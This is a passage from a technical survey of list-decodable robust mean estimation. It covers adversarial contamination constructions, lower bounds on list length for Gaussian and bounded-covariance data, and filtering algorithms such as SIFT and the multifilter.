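Suppose the adversary copies a Gaussian honest cloud exactly and places the copy 100σ away. With 100,000 points in each cloud and r = 6.3σ, no tight group of 50,000 can contain 2,500 points from each cloud. The means of those two subsets would be nearly 100σ apart, but the means of two subsets of that size in a tight group can differ by at most 2r = 12.6σ. Even 500 points from the other cloud would be too many, because they would shift the mean of a 2,500-point subset containing them by about 20σ. The two clouds therefore end up in different groups.

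As with the two identical clouds earlier, the method can separate the copy from the honest data but cannot determine which is fake, so the list must contain a candidate within 12.6σ of each cloud's mean.

If the fake group is close to the honest one, the method may not separate them. Suppose the honest tenth of the data is a spherical Gaussian around μ, and the adversary centres the other nine tenths 3.16σ away along a direction v, with variance σ² in every other direction and none along v. The full data set then has variance σ² along v, of which 0.1σ² comes from the spread of the honest points and 0.9σ² from the distance between the two centres. Its covariance matrix is exactly that of a clean sample, but its mean is 2.8σ from μ.

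This example illustrates an obstacle that Diakonikolas and colleagues describe, in which the overall mean can be off by order σ/√α even though no direction has unusually large variance. The error cannot be much larger, because the honest points are a tenth of a set with variance at most σ², so by Cauchy–Schwarz their mean is at most 3σ from the mean of the whole set. The "little" bias in the intuition of Charikar and colleagues can therefore be several standard deviations when α is small, far more than the ordinary sampling error in a large data set. Other statistics would reveal the adversary in this example, since 90% of the points lie in a perfectly flat sheet. Methods that also use higher moments can exploit such differences.

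Chen and colleagues point out that any argument that relies on a small overlap cannot distinguish the honest distribution from a biased slice of it that has probability α. If a fake cloud is built around only the outermost tenth of the honest points in some direction, its mean may be close to the mean of that tenth and far from μ.

An adversary can exploit this with Gaussian data. Suppose that 100,000 of a million points are honest. A tenth of these lie more than 1.28σ beyond μ in a direction v. A Gaussian cloud of 100,000 points centred 2.56σ from μ along v would be denser than the honest cloud everywhere past the halfway point at 1.28σ. The adversary can therefore build this second cloud by adding 90,000 bad points to the 10,000 honest ones already there. The result looks exactly like a clean sample, but its mean is off by 2.56σ.

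If the adversary built only one such cloud, the other 90,000 honest points could still form a tight group, and the list could include a candidate close to μ. But the adversary has enough bad points to build nine clouds in perpendicular directions, which together contain about 61% of the honest points. That leaves fewer than the 50,000 honest points needed for another group. If the adversary scatters its remaining bad points far apart, they cannot form a group either. The search could then end with 18 groups, two from each fake cloud, and every candidate on the list would be about 2.56σ from μ.

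This error is within the guarantee of 4.7σ, but more data would not reduce it. All 100,000 honest points are still in the data set and form a Gaussian cloud around μ. The search can miss this cloud because groups are not allowed to share points, and most of the cloud's points already belong to other groups. Chen and colleagues get smaller errors by allowing the candidate clouds to overlap, but their list is longer.

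### Detecting a conflict and finding the groups

A method can detect a conflict between parts of the data. Under bounded covariance, if two sets that each contain at least α²n/4 points have means more than 4σ/√α apart, at least one of them must contain bad points, but the conflict does not show which one.

The proof also gives no practical way to find the groups. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 points, and the number grows exponentially with n. Checking a single group is easy under bounded covariance, however. Any half of the honest points has variance at most 2σ² in every direction, so we can require this instead of tightness and get the same error bound of 4σ/√α. We can check this condition with the same eigenvalue test as in the filter.

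For resilience in general, *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can even check whether a set is resilient. The existing algorithms for resilient data had to solve this problem as one of their steps.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if deleting any half of a set moves its mean by at most ρ, then at least half of its points form a group whose variance is at most 288ρ² in every direction, regardless of the dimension. The constant is large, but the result lets an algorithm for resilient data look for groups with small variance instead of checking resilience directly. The efficient algorithms for small α also use variance, and they avoid searching over subsets by removing or reweighting points step by step.

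## How accurate the answer can be, and how long the list must be

At α = 0.1, the proof with disjoint groups guarantees an error of at most 12.6σ under bounded covariance and 4.7σ for Gaussian data. A better proof could lower these numbers, but Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the improvement is at most a constant factor when the list's length is at most a fixed power of 1/α. If the honest data is Gaussian, a long enough list can achieve any desired accuracy, and the length needed does not depend on d. Under bounded covariance alone, a longer list cannot improve the rate unless its length grows with d.

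### Heavy tails can hide a mean in every direction

The limit for bounded covariance comes from a distribution in which each of the d coordinates of a data point is independently σ/√(2α) with probability α, −σ/√(2α) with probability α, and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance σ².

For any coordinate i, the points where it is positive make up a fraction α of the data. These points all have the same value of coordinate i, and their other coordinates vary as before, so the points have variance at most σ² in every direction and could be the honest ones. Their mean is on axis i, at distance σ/√(2α) from the origin. Each of the d coordinates therefore gives a possible true mean, and any two of these means are σ/√α apart.

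Each candidate can be closer than σ/(2√α) to at most one of these means. A list with fewer than d/2 candidates therefore has an error of at least σ/(2√α) for more than half of the means, however much data we have. At α = 0.1 this lower bound is 1.6σ, and with d = 10,000 it applies to every list with fewer than 5,000 candidates. The best guarantee for 20 candidates is therefore between 1.6σ and 12.6σ.

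Bounds on higher moments reduce the error but leave the same obstacle. A fraction α of the data at distance D adds αDᵏ to the average k-th power of the distance, so a bound on that average still allows D to be of order α^(−1/k). Diakonikolas and colleagues build a one-dimensional distribution that contains a Gaussian of weight α centred at a distance of order (kα)^(−1/k) from the origin, in units of σ. They adjust the density near the origin so that the first k moments of the whole distribution exactly match those of a standard Gaussian. With an independent copy in each coordinate, there are again d possible means, and a list with an error much below α^(−1/k) must have length proportional to d. The central moments of the honest distribution in this example also match those of a Gaussian up to order k, so knowing these moments exactly would not help.

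The table shows the best possible error in three cases, without constant factors.

| Honest distribution | Order of the best error | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | List lengths the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ/√α | 3.2σ | 10σ | Any length that depends only on α |
| Average fourth power at most σ⁴ in every direction | σ/α^(1/4) | 1.8σ | 3.2σ | Any length that depends only on α |
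| Spherical Gaussian with variance σ² | σ√log(1/α) | 1.5σ | 2.1σ | Any fixed power of 1/α |

The rows leave out constants, so they are better for comparing how fast the error grows than how large it is. With eighth powers, the formula would give 1.3σ at α = 0.1, which is less than for a Gaussian, because a Gaussian, whose average eighth power is 105σ⁸, does not meet the condition with the same σ.

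### How one Gaussian hides many others

Charikar and colleagues found the limit σ√log(1/α) for Gaussian data with an unknown covariance matrix. Diakonikolas and colleagues later showed that it still holds when the honest data is known to be spherical with a known variance. The University of Washington's *Lecture 9* (2025) gives a short version of their construction, in which one large Gaussian cloud supplies most of the points for many smaller ones.

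Let half of the data be a spherical Gaussian cloud around the origin. The adversary wants to complete a smaller cloud, with a fraction α of the data, centred at a distance s from the origin in some direction v. It needs to add points only where the small cloud is denser than the large one. Comparing the two densities shows that this happens only at distances greater than

s/2 + σ² log(1/(2α))/s

along v. For α = 0.1 and s = σ, this is everything beyond 2.1σ. Only 13% of the small cloud lies that far out, and the large cloud already supplies about two thirds of the points needed there. The adversary can complete the small cloud by adding just 0.46% of the data.

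With the half of the data that remains, the adversary can complete 107 such clouds in perpendicular directions. Each has the same size and shape as the honest cloud, so any of the 107 centres could be the true mean. The centres are 1.41σ apart, so no list entry can be within 0.7σ of two of them. A list that guarantees an error below 0.7σ therefore needs at least 107 entries.

If the centres are closer to the origin, each cloud costs the adversary far less. The same calculation at α = 0.1 gives these minimum lengths:

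| Distance of the centres from the origin | To guarantee an error below | The list needs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.59σ | 1.1σ | 21 entries |
| σ | 0.7σ | 107 entries |
| 0.5σ | 0.35σ | about 27,000 entries |
| 0.25σ | 0.17σ | about 10¹² entries |
| 0.1σ | 0.07σ | about 10⁶⁰ entries |

The first row shows that no list of 20 candidates can guarantee an error below 1.1σ. The nearest-centre cell argument in the last section gave a guarantee of 4σ for 20 candidates, so the best possible guarantee for a list of that length is between 1.1σ and 4σ.

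Nearly perpendicular directions work almost as well as exactly perpendicular ones. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d, so a very large number of clouds can fit in a moderate number of dimensions.

For small s, the part of the small cloud that needs extra points starts about σ² log(1/(2α))/s from its centre. The share of a Gaussian beyond that distance is roughly exp(−σ² log²(1/(2α))/(2s²)), and the adversary can create roughly the inverse of that share in clouds. Diakonikolas and colleagues expressed the result as a lower limit on error, which in a high enough dimension is of the order of σ√(log(1/α)/m) for a list of (1/α)^m candidates. Squaring the length of the list doubles m, which lowers this limit only by a factor of √2.

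In the heavy-tailed example, the displaced points were already part of the main distribution, so the adversary could add possible means without using any more data, and only the number of dimensions limited how many there were. Each additional Gaussian cloud, by contrast, uses up a small share of the data. This suggests that the number of possible means might have a limit that does not depend on d, in which case a list of that length could include a close approximation to every one of them.

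### Longer lists for Gaussian data

If one candidate on a short list is within R of the true mean, we can get within ε of the mean by covering the ball of radius R around each candidate with a grid that has a point within ε of every location in the ball. In d dimensions, this takes about (R/ε)^d points per ball. With R = 4σ, ε = 0.1σ and 20 candidates, about 40,000 points are enough in two dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, the number of points has about 16,000 digits.

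Until November 2025, nobody had shown that any list length independent of d would be enough. Chen and colleagues then proved that for Gaussian data, a list of length

L = exp(C log²(1/α)/ε²)

can achieve any error ε up to 10√log(1/α), where ε is in units of σ and C is a constant. By the construction with hidden clouds, a list of this form is also necessary in high dimensions, though with a smaller constant in the exponent. The lower bound was thus essentially known in 2017, and the new part is that a list of this length is enough.

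At ε = √log(1/α), the formula becomes (1/α)^C, which agrees with the earlier results for lists of polynomial length. Halving the error ε quadruples the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 100 candidates would grow to 10⁸, and halving ε again would make it 10³².

Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with the example α = 0.25, and ask whether a slightly longer list could achieve an error of 0.01σ. Their theorem shows that such a list exists and that its length does not depend on d. But because of the hidden clouds, the list must have more than 10⁵⁰⁰ entries when d is high enough. Lists of realistic length can achieve errors somewhat below σ, but not a small fraction of it.

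Linear regression has a similar tradeoff between list length and accuracy. Each data point is a vector x with a response β·x plus noise of standard deviation σ, and the aim is to list candidates for β. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) proves that a list of order (1/α)^k candidates has an error of at least order σ/(α√(k log(1/α))). At α = 0.1, raising k from 2 to 8 lengthens the list from 100 to 10⁸ candidates and halves this lower bound from 4.7σ to 2.3σ, ignoring constants. The theorem holds for k up to order 1/(α² log(1/α)), at which point the bound is of order σ.

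The expression in the exponent, which determines how many candidates list-decodable estimation needs, also determines how many data points are needed in a problem that has a single answer. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies a spherical Gaussian from which an adversary can hide points. The chance of hiding a point may depend on its position, but every point stays visible with probability at least α. Two Gaussians a distance ε apart can then produce the same visible data wherever neither is more than 1/α times as dense as the other. The visible data need differ only beyond about log(1/α)/ε from the centres, measured along the line through them and again in units of σ. A sample of fewer than about exp(log²(1/α)/(2ε²)) points is unlikely to include any that far out.

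### Why counting overlaps is not enough

Earlier proofs that a short list exists rely on possible honest groups sharing few points. In the version by Diakonikolas and colleagues, each candidate centre has its own set of αn points. Along any given direction, nearly all of these points lie within a distance u of the centre. They choose u so that, along any direction, at most a fraction α/20 of the honest distribution lies farther than u from the mean. For Gaussian data at α = 0.1, u is 2.8σ.

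If two centres are at least 2u apart, every data point is at least u from one of them along the line between them. At most a fraction α/10 of each set can be that far from its own centre, so the two sets have few points in common. The data therefore cannot hold 5/α such sets, so there are fewer than 5/α centres. This limits the list to order 1/α candidates, with an error of at most 2u, or 5.6σ in this case.

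The argument stops working when the centres are close together. Two Gaussian clouds of the same size can share 62% of their points if their centres are σ apart, and 96% if they are 0.1σ apart. This kind of counting therefore can't rule out a very large number of such clouds fitting into the same data.

The attack with nine fake clouds revealed a similar weakness in proofs that rely only on finding a large enough overlap with the honest points. Chen and colleagues therefore use the exact shape of the Gaussian density and count how many clouds, which may overlap, can fit under the density of the data.

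### How many possible means can there be?

Chen and colleagues call the possible means of the last section α-consistent. These are the locations where a Gaussian cloud containing a fraction α of the data would fit under the data's density. To build the longer list, they use the same picking process, again with unlimited data, but allow picks as close together as ε. They must prove that this process ends after at most L picks.

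Suppose the procedure has produced l centres μ₁, …, μ_l. As before, each centre's cell is the set of points closer to it than to any other centre. Let qᵢ be the fraction of the cloud around μᵢ that lies in μᵢ's cell. That cell then contains at least a fraction αqᵢ of the data. Since the cells do not overlap, the sum of all αqᵢ is at most 1, so the sum of all qᵢ is at most 1/α.

For the short list in the last section, the centres were at least 10√log(1/α) apart, so each qᵢ was at least 1/2, and 4/α centres were enough to push the sum of the qᵢ above its maximum of 1/α. When the centres are closer together, most of each cloud may lie in other cells, and each qᵢ can be tiny. The proof must show that the sum still exceeds 1/α once l is large enough.

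It first compares the cells with another way of dividing up space. Let x be a random point from a standard Gaussian around the origin. Let Aᵢ be the region where centre i has the largest product μᵢ·x, and let pᵢ be the probability that x falls in Aᵢ. The regions divide up all of space, so the pᵢ add up to one.

Now shift the same random point to centre i. The result, μᵢ + x, lies in cell i if

x·(μⱼ − μᵢ) < ‖μⱼ − μᵢ‖²/2 for every other centre j.

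If x is in Aᵢ, the left side is negative. Moving x by up to ε/2 raises it by at most (ε/2)‖μⱼ − μᵢ‖, which is no more than the right side because the centres are at least ε apart. The point therefore still lands in cell i if x is within ε/2 of Aᵢ, so qᵢ is at least the probability of this enlarged region.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much probability the enlargement adds. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least when we extend it by a fixed distance. A half-space with probability 0.1 starts 1.28σ from the centre, and extending it by 0.5σ raises its probability to 0.22. A half-space with probability 10⁻⁶ starts 4.75σ from the centre, and the same extension multiplies its probability by about 10.5. Small regions gain the most in relative terms because a Gaussian's density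 changes by a larger factor over the same distance when far from the centre.

Suppose there were a million possible means at least σ apart, and all the pᵢ were equal to 10⁻⁶. The sum of the qᵢ would then be at least 10.5, but at α = 0.1 it can be at most 10, so this case is impossible. More generally, the enlargement multiplies a small probability pᵢ by at least about exp(cε√log(1/pᵢ)) for some constant c. If all l regions are equally likely, the sum of the qᵢ is at least exp(cε√log l). Since the sum cannot exceed 1/α, log l is at most log²(1/α)/(c²ε²), which is the exponent in the theorem.

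### When the regions are unequal

The regions need not be equally likely, and the argument would fail for some sets of probabilities. If these were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first few regions would contain nearly all the probability and gain little from the enlargement. The sum of the qᵢ would then stay below a fixed limit no matter how many centres there were.

Chen and colleagues rule this out with an inequality that Vladimir Sudakov published in 1969. The products μᵢ·x are dependent Gaussian random variables, because they all come from the same x. Sudakov's inequality implies that if the l centres are at least ε apart, the largest product is on average at least a constant times ε√log l, so it keeps growing as we add centres.

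If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the largest product could not grow like this. Let r be the largest distance of any centre from the origin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, region Aᵢ adds at most r√pᵢ to the average of the largest product. These contributions total at most about 2.4r, however many regions there are. For large l this contradicts Sudakov's inequality, so the probability cannot be concentrated in a few regions. The full proof extends this reasoning to all possible sets of probabilities and shows that the probabilities are spread out enough for the sum of the qᵢ to grow.

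The bound gets weaker as r grows relative to ε. Applying it directly to a ball of radius 10√log(1/α) around each of the 4/α short-list centres would give a list of length exp(C log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶). At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the exponent would be about 1,800C, compared with 21C in the final theorem.

To avoid this loss, the proof reduces the radius in steps. It covers the possible means in each ball with balls of half the radius, and repeats this until the radius is below ε. In each step, the centres are at least half a radius apart, so the ratio of r to the separation is at most two. Each step to a new radius ρ multiplies the number of balls by at most exp(C log²(1/α)/ρ²). Since 1/ρ² quadruples from one step to the next, the last step contributes about three quarters of the total exponent, which is therefore still of order log²(1/α)/ε².

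All of this assumes we know the density of the data everywhere. With finite data, it is enough to take each region bounded by at most l hyperplanes and compare the share of data points in it with the share expected under a Gaussian. The nearest-centre cells are regions of this type. Standard results on uniform convergence suggest that a number of data points polynomial in d and L would make all these comparisons accurate enough. But searching for the centres directly would still take time exponential in d.

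### An algorithm that uses moments

The usual way to get an efficient algorithm from such a proof is the sum-of-squares method, a family of convex programs that turns certain proofs about polynomials into algorithms. Chen and colleagues found no easy way to apply it here, because the isoperimetric inequality is hard to express as statements about polynomials. Instead, they first reduce the number of dimensions, then search the remaining space.

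The algorithm starts with a list of order 1/α candidates from an earlier method, which has an error of order σ√log(1/α). It treats each candidate in turn as the origin, and the case that matters is when μ is within that error of the candidate. The remaining steps are as follows, with σ = 1.

1. Filter the data using Hermite polynomials of degree up to 2k, where k is 100 log²(1/α)/ε². The first three are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. The degree-t polynomial averages exactly mᵗ over a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. In d dimensions, it becomes an array of dᵗ numbers for each data point. If the average array over all remaining points is too large for some t, the algorithm scores each point mainly by how well its own array aligns with the average, and deletes a point at random with probability proportional to its score.
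2. Find a subspace that nearly contains μ. The algorithm rearranges each average array into a matrix with d rows and keeps the directions that belong to its largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. The filter has limited the size of the arrays, so only a limited number of singular values can be large. The subspace has dimension k^O(k), which does not depend on d.
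3. Search a fine grid in this subspace. For each grid point, a convex program looks for weights between 0 and 1 that add up to αn and make the weighted data look Gaussian around that point, in the sense that the moments up to a high order are nearly correct. If such weights exist, the algorithm adds the grid point to the list unless it is within ε/2 of an earlier entry.

The filter in step 1 can work even though most of the data is bad, because it only acts when the average array is so large that honest points account for at most a fraction e^(−100k) of the total score. It therefore almost never deletes an honest point. The high threshold also lets many bad points survive, which is why the subspace in step 2 needs so many dimensions.

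To see why μ must be close to the subspace, suppose it had a component longer than ε in a perpendicular direction w. The square of the degree-k Hermite polynomial of w·x has average k! over a standard Gaussian, but the shift would raise its average over the honest points to at least 3k!/α. The honest points make up at least about a fraction α of the remaining data, so the average over all the remaining data would be at least 3k!. But outside the subspace, the averages of all Hermite polynomials up to degree 2k are close to zero, which keeps the average of the square below 2k! and contradicts the lower bound of 3k!.

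Step 3 needs a separate argument to limit the length of the list, because matching moments is a weaker condition than being a possible mean. Chen and colleagues show that if enough moments match, the weighted points have nearly the same share in every nearest-centre cell as a true Gaussian cloud. The proof for unlimited data then applies with small changes, and the list again has length exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)). The number of moments required is exponential in log²(1/α)/ε².

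### What the algorithm costs

The algorithm needs about d^(C log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(L) data points. Its running time is

d^(C log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/ε²))),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues' informal version of the theorem has only one exponential in the second term, but this must be a slip, since the algorithm could not even read exp(L) data points in that time.

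The method is efficient in the sense that, for fixed α and ε, the data and computation it needs grow polynomially with d. But it is far from practical even for modest goals. If α = 0.1, ε = σ and the unspecified constants are set to one, the list has about 200 entries, but exp(L) is about 10⁸⁷ data points. In step 1, k is 530, so the Hermite polynomials go up to degree 1,060. With d = 10,000, the largest array would have 10⁴²⁴⁰ entries.

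The theorem is thus mainly evidence that accurate lists can be found without time exponential in d. It does not show how quickly one could find a list of 200 candidates in practice. The enormous second term comes from the search and the large number of moments it has to match. The bound on the list's length does not by itself require such a large term.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the honest points being Gaussian. If we know only that the variance is bounded, or that the first few moments match those of a Gaussian, the examples at the start of this section show that a list whose length doesn't depend on the dimension can't achieve small error. Getting an error well below σ therefore requires assumptions about the shape of the honest distribution far out in its tails, where data are scarce and the assumptions are hardest to check.

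### What a few trusted points gain

An accurate list is most useful together with trusted points, because a person cannot choose among thousands of candidates by looking at them. The tournament needs a number of trusted points proportional to log L/ε². For the longer lists, this is

log²(1/α)/ε⁴

up to a constant, with ε again in units of σ. The large list matters little because only its logarithm counts. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the error in earlier semi-verified results typically depends on α and does not shrink as the number of trusted points grows. With the new lists, additional trusted points do make the answer more accurate, provided there is enough untrusted data.

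Achieving the same error by simply averaging trusted points requires d/ε² of them. The comparison below uses d = 10,000 and α = 0.1 and again sets unknown constants to one.

| Error | Trusted points for the tournament | Trusted points for a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.5σ | 85 | 40,000 |
| 0.1σ | 53,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the error takes 16 times as many trusted points with the tournament, but only four times as many with the average. The two methods therefore need about the same number when ε is about log(1/α)/√d, or 0.023σ in this example. Below that error, the untrusted data no longer reduce the number of trusted points needed with this method. Above it, the tournament can need far fewer trusted points than the average, but with the algorithm of Chen and colleagues it requires an impossible amount of untrusted data and computation.

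## Filtering along directions of large variance

When the honest data has bounded covariance, algorithms that need far less computation can produce a short list of candidate means, at least one of which has error of order σ/√α. Several of them adapt the filter used when only a minority of the data is bad. That filter looks for a direction with suspiciously large variance and removes the points responsible for it. It needs adapting because it can remove the honest points when most of the data is bad.

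The filter is guaranteed only to remove at least as many bad points as honest ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 points are honest, it could delete all of them along with 1,000 bad points and still meet this guarantee. Even deleting two bad points for every honest one would not be enough, because the honest points could all be gone once the filter had deleted 30% of the data. To keep the honest share from falling, the filter has to delete at least nine bad points for every honest one.

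The scores also fail when most of the data is bad. In the attack from the first section, the adversary placed a tenth of the points 100σ from the rest. Those points had nine tenths of the total score, and one round of filtering removed them. If instead those points are honest and the large cloud is bad, the data and scores are the same, so the filter removes the honest points.

### A distant mean creates variance

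The repair starts from an inequality in University of Washington's *Lecture 10* (2025). It amounts to the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the distance between the mean of a subset and the mean of the whole set, applied to the honest points as a subset of the data. We shift the data so that the average of all n points is 0. We write μ for the mean of the honest points and assume that their variance is at most σ² in every direction. The variance of the data along v, the unit vector pointing from 0 towards μ, is then at least α‖μ‖².

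In the example, the honest points are centered 90σ from the overall average, so the variance along v must be at least 810σ². Conversely, if the variance along some direction is at most Cσ², then μ is within σ√(C/α) of the average along that direction. With C = 4 and α = 0.1, this bound is 6.3σ.

The same argument works for a whole subspace. Suppose only k directions have large variance, and let V be the subspace they span. Outside V, the average of the data is a good enough estimate of μ. Inside V, the algorithm can use the list of random data points, whose error grows with the number of dimensions. V has only k dimensions, so the squared distance between an honest point and μ, after projecting both onto V, averages at most kσ². For k = 40, at least half of the honest points are within 8.9σ of μ in V, compared with about 100σ in all 10,000 dimensions.

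Each candidate on the list takes its coordinates in V from a random data point and its coordinates in the remaining directions from the average of the data. The algorithm therefore only has to reduce the number of directions of large variance to order 1/α, whereas the filter for a bad minority has to remove them all.

The filter could hardly aim to leave fewer than about 1/α directions of large variance. When α = 1/10, ten equally large clouds with distant centres can create large variance in nine directions. Any of the clouds could be the honest one, so removing the variance in one of these directions could mean deleting the honest points. If many more than 1/α directions have large variance, distant clouds that each contain a fraction α of the points cannot account for all of them, which makes it possible to remove points safely.

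### Scoring many directions together

Suppose first that the k largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix all equal Cσ². The lecture scores each point by the squared length of its projection onto V. It sets C = 11 and k = 10/α, which gives 100 directions when α = 0.1.

The average score over all the data is the sum of the variances in the 100 directions, or 1,100σ². For the honest points, spread around μ contributes at most σ² per direction, or 100σ² in total, and the distance from μ to the mean of all the data contributes at most ‖μ‖². Since no direction has variance above 11σ², the inequality limits ‖μ‖² to 11σ²/0.1 = 110σ². The honest points therefore score at most 210σ² on average, less than a fifth of the average score over all the data.

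With only one direction, the honest points could score about 110σ² because of their distance from the average, while the data as a whole averaged only 11σ². Adding directions raises the overall average in proportion to k but doesn't raise the limit on ‖μ‖², because μ is a single vector with a fixed length.

In the lecture, a round of filtering must meet the safety condition that the average score of honest points is at most half the average score of all points. The filter then deletes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Honest points make up a fraction α of the data, so under this condition they account for at most a fraction α/2 of the expected deletions.

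A round that removes 2,000 of the 10,000 points removes at most 100 honest points in expectation. If the actual number is also at most 100, then at least 900 of the remaining 8,000 points are honest, and the honest share rises from 10% to at least 11.25%.

### Keeping the honest share high enough

The filter may delete the honest points closest to μ, leaving the remaining honest points more spread out than the original set. If a fraction s of the honest points remains, their variance around μ can be as large as σ²/s. The rise in the honest share has to make up for this increase in variance.

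*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*, the paper on which the lecture is based, tracks both effects with a condition called saturation, which requires that at least a fraction √β of the honest points remain when a fraction β of all the data remains. In the example, β is 0.8 and at least 0.9 of the honest points remain, so the condition holds, since √0.8 ≈ 0.894.

If a safe round removes a fraction δ of the current data, it removes at most a fraction δ/2 of the current honest points. Since 1 − δ/2 is at least √(1 − δ), the condition still holds after the round. Multiplying these fractions over successive safe rounds shows that it holds throughout. For 10,000 points, of which 1,000 are honest, the condition gives the following limits.

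| Points remaining | Honest points, at least | Honest share, at least | Variance of the honest points, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | σ² |
| 8,000 | 894 | 11.2% | 1.12σ² |
| 5,000 | 707 | 14.1% | 1.41σ² |
| 2,500 | 500 | 20% | 2σ² |
| 1,000 | 316 | 31.6% | 3.16σ² |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 10σ² |

The attainable squared error is on the order of the honest points' variance divided by their share of the data. In every row, the last column divided by the third is 10σ², so the problem never gets harder by more than a constant factor, however much data the filter removes. The last row also shows that the process must stop before fewer than α²n points remain, because the honest points would then have to outnumber all the remaining points.

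The stopping rule has to allow for the larger honest variance. When only a quarter of the data is left, for example, the threshold should be twice the original. The lecture describes this adjustment, but its pseudocode does not include it.

Random deletion also makes these statements true only on average. The research version avoids this by giving each point a weight and, in each round, multiplying it by 1 − s/s_max, where s is the point's score and s_max is the highest score. The total weight replaces the number of points, and the limits hold exactly. Each round reduces the weight of the highest-scoring point to zero, so there are at most n rounds.

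### When the variances are unequal

The k largest eigenvalues are generally not equal, and a distant honest cloud may cause the largest one. Suppose the honest cloud is again 90σ from the average, so the variance in that direction is about 900σ², and bad points create a variance of 11σ² in each of 99 other directions. The average score is then about 2,000σ², but honest points score about 8,200σ², so the filter would delete them at about four times the average rate.

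Whitening solves this by rescaling the k directions so that the data have variance one in each. A point's score becomes the sum of its squared positions along the k eigenvectors, each divided by the matching eigenvalue. The average score over all points is then exactly 100. For the honest points, their distance from the overall mean contributes about 8,100/900 = 9, and their spread contributes at most 1/11 in each of the other 99 directions, or 9 in total. Their average score is therefore at most about 18, well below half the overall average.

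Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*, call the resulting algorithm SIFT, for Subspace Isotropic Filtering. It takes α and σ as known and sets k to 4/α:

1. Compute the weighted average and covariance matrix of the data, and find the k directions of largest variance.
2. If the k-th largest variance is below 4σ²/√β, where β is the fraction of the weight that remains, go to step 4.
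3. Compute the whitened scores, reduce the weights in proportion to them, and return to step 1.
4. Pick data points at random. For each one, return a candidate that combines its position in the k directions with the weighted average in all the others.

These constants are just large enough. At α = 0.1, there are 40 directions and the average score is 40. The spread of the honest points contributes at most 1/4 per direction to their average score, or 10 in total. The distance between their mean and the overall mean contributes at most 1/α, which is also 10, because the inequality also applies to the rescaled data. The honest points' average score is therefore at most 20, half of the overall average.

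One of SIFT's candidates has squared error at most 22σ²/α. At α = 0.1, its error is at most 14.8σ, close to the 12.6σ from the proof with disjoint groups, which gave no practical way to find the groups. To keep the risk of failure below 1%, SIFT returns 106 candidates. A greedy selection like the one for random data points shortens the list to 20 but makes the proven error bound larger.

### Splitting the data with a multifilter

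*List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) had earlier given a method that works with one direction at a time. Its multifilter sometimes splits the data into two overlapping subsets, then continues with each separately. It builds on a 2017 multifilter for spherical Gaussians, but cannot use the light tails of a Gaussian to recognise bad points.

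In each round, the algorithm finds a direction v of nearly maximal variance and projects the points onto it. It then cuts off a fraction α/8 of the weight at each end and marks the interval that remains. At most a quarter as many honest points as there were originally can lie outside this interval, so the honest mean must be inside it or within 2σ of it.

The next step depends on the variance of the points in an interval with the same centre and twice the length. If this variance is at most a constant times σ²log²(2/α), the algorithm doesn't need to split. If the variance of all the data along v is also small, it returns the average as a candidate. Otherwise, points further out are causing the large variance, and the algorithm reduces the weight of each point in proportion to its squared distance from the marked interval. It can't discard distant points outright, because with heavy tails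 some of them may be honest.

If the variance within the longer interval is large, reducing the weight of distant points won't solve the problem, because the points may form several groups far apart, any of which could contain the honest points. The algorithm therefore chooses a position t and a margin R and forms two overlapping subsets. One contains every point to the right of t − R, and the other contains every point to the left of t + R, so they share the points in a strip of width 2R.

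The honest mean is on one side of t, and the subset for that side contains every point within R of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this subset leaves out at most a fraction 2σ²/R² of the remaining honest points. The algorithm also requires each subset to leave out at least a fraction 48 log₂(2/α)σ²/R² of all the data. At α = 0.1 and R = 46σ, the subset for the honest mean's side leaves out at most 0.1% of the remaining honest points but at least about 10% of all the data.

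A suitable split always exists when the algorithm looks for one. If there were none, the share of points further than a distance s from the median would be at most a constant times log(2/α)σ²/s². The variance in the longer interval would then be at most of order σ²log²(2/α), and the algorithm would not have tried to split the data.

Repeated splitting could produce an enormous number of subsets. To prevent this, the algorithm requires the squares of the two subset sizes to sum to at most the square of the original set's size. For example, a set of 10,000 points may split into subsets of 8,000 and 6,000, but not into two subsets of 8,000.

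The squared sizes of the final subsets therefore add up to at most n². The algorithm discards any subset whose size falls below αn/2, so each remaining subset contributes at least α²n²/4 to this sum. At most 4/α² subsets can remain, or 400 at α = 0.1. Most of them may be useless, but at least one sequence of choices preserves the honest points. A final step keeps only candidates that are far enough apart, which reduces the list to order 1/α entries.

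Along the right sequence, the fraction of honest points lost in each round is at most 1/(24 log₂(2/α)) of the fraction of data lost. At α = 0.1, this is about 1/104, whereas SIFT allows 1/2. The multifilter has a stricter limit because its proof requires three quarters of the honest points to survive until the end. Because the data can halve only about log₂(2/α) times before a subset becomes too small, this limit keeps the total loss of honest points below a quarter.

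Because the multifilter accepts a variance of order σ²log²(1/α), the inequality at the start of this section allows an error of order σ log(1/α)/√α. This is larger than the best possible rate by a factor of log(1/α), or 2.3 at α = 0.1.

### Removing one group at a time

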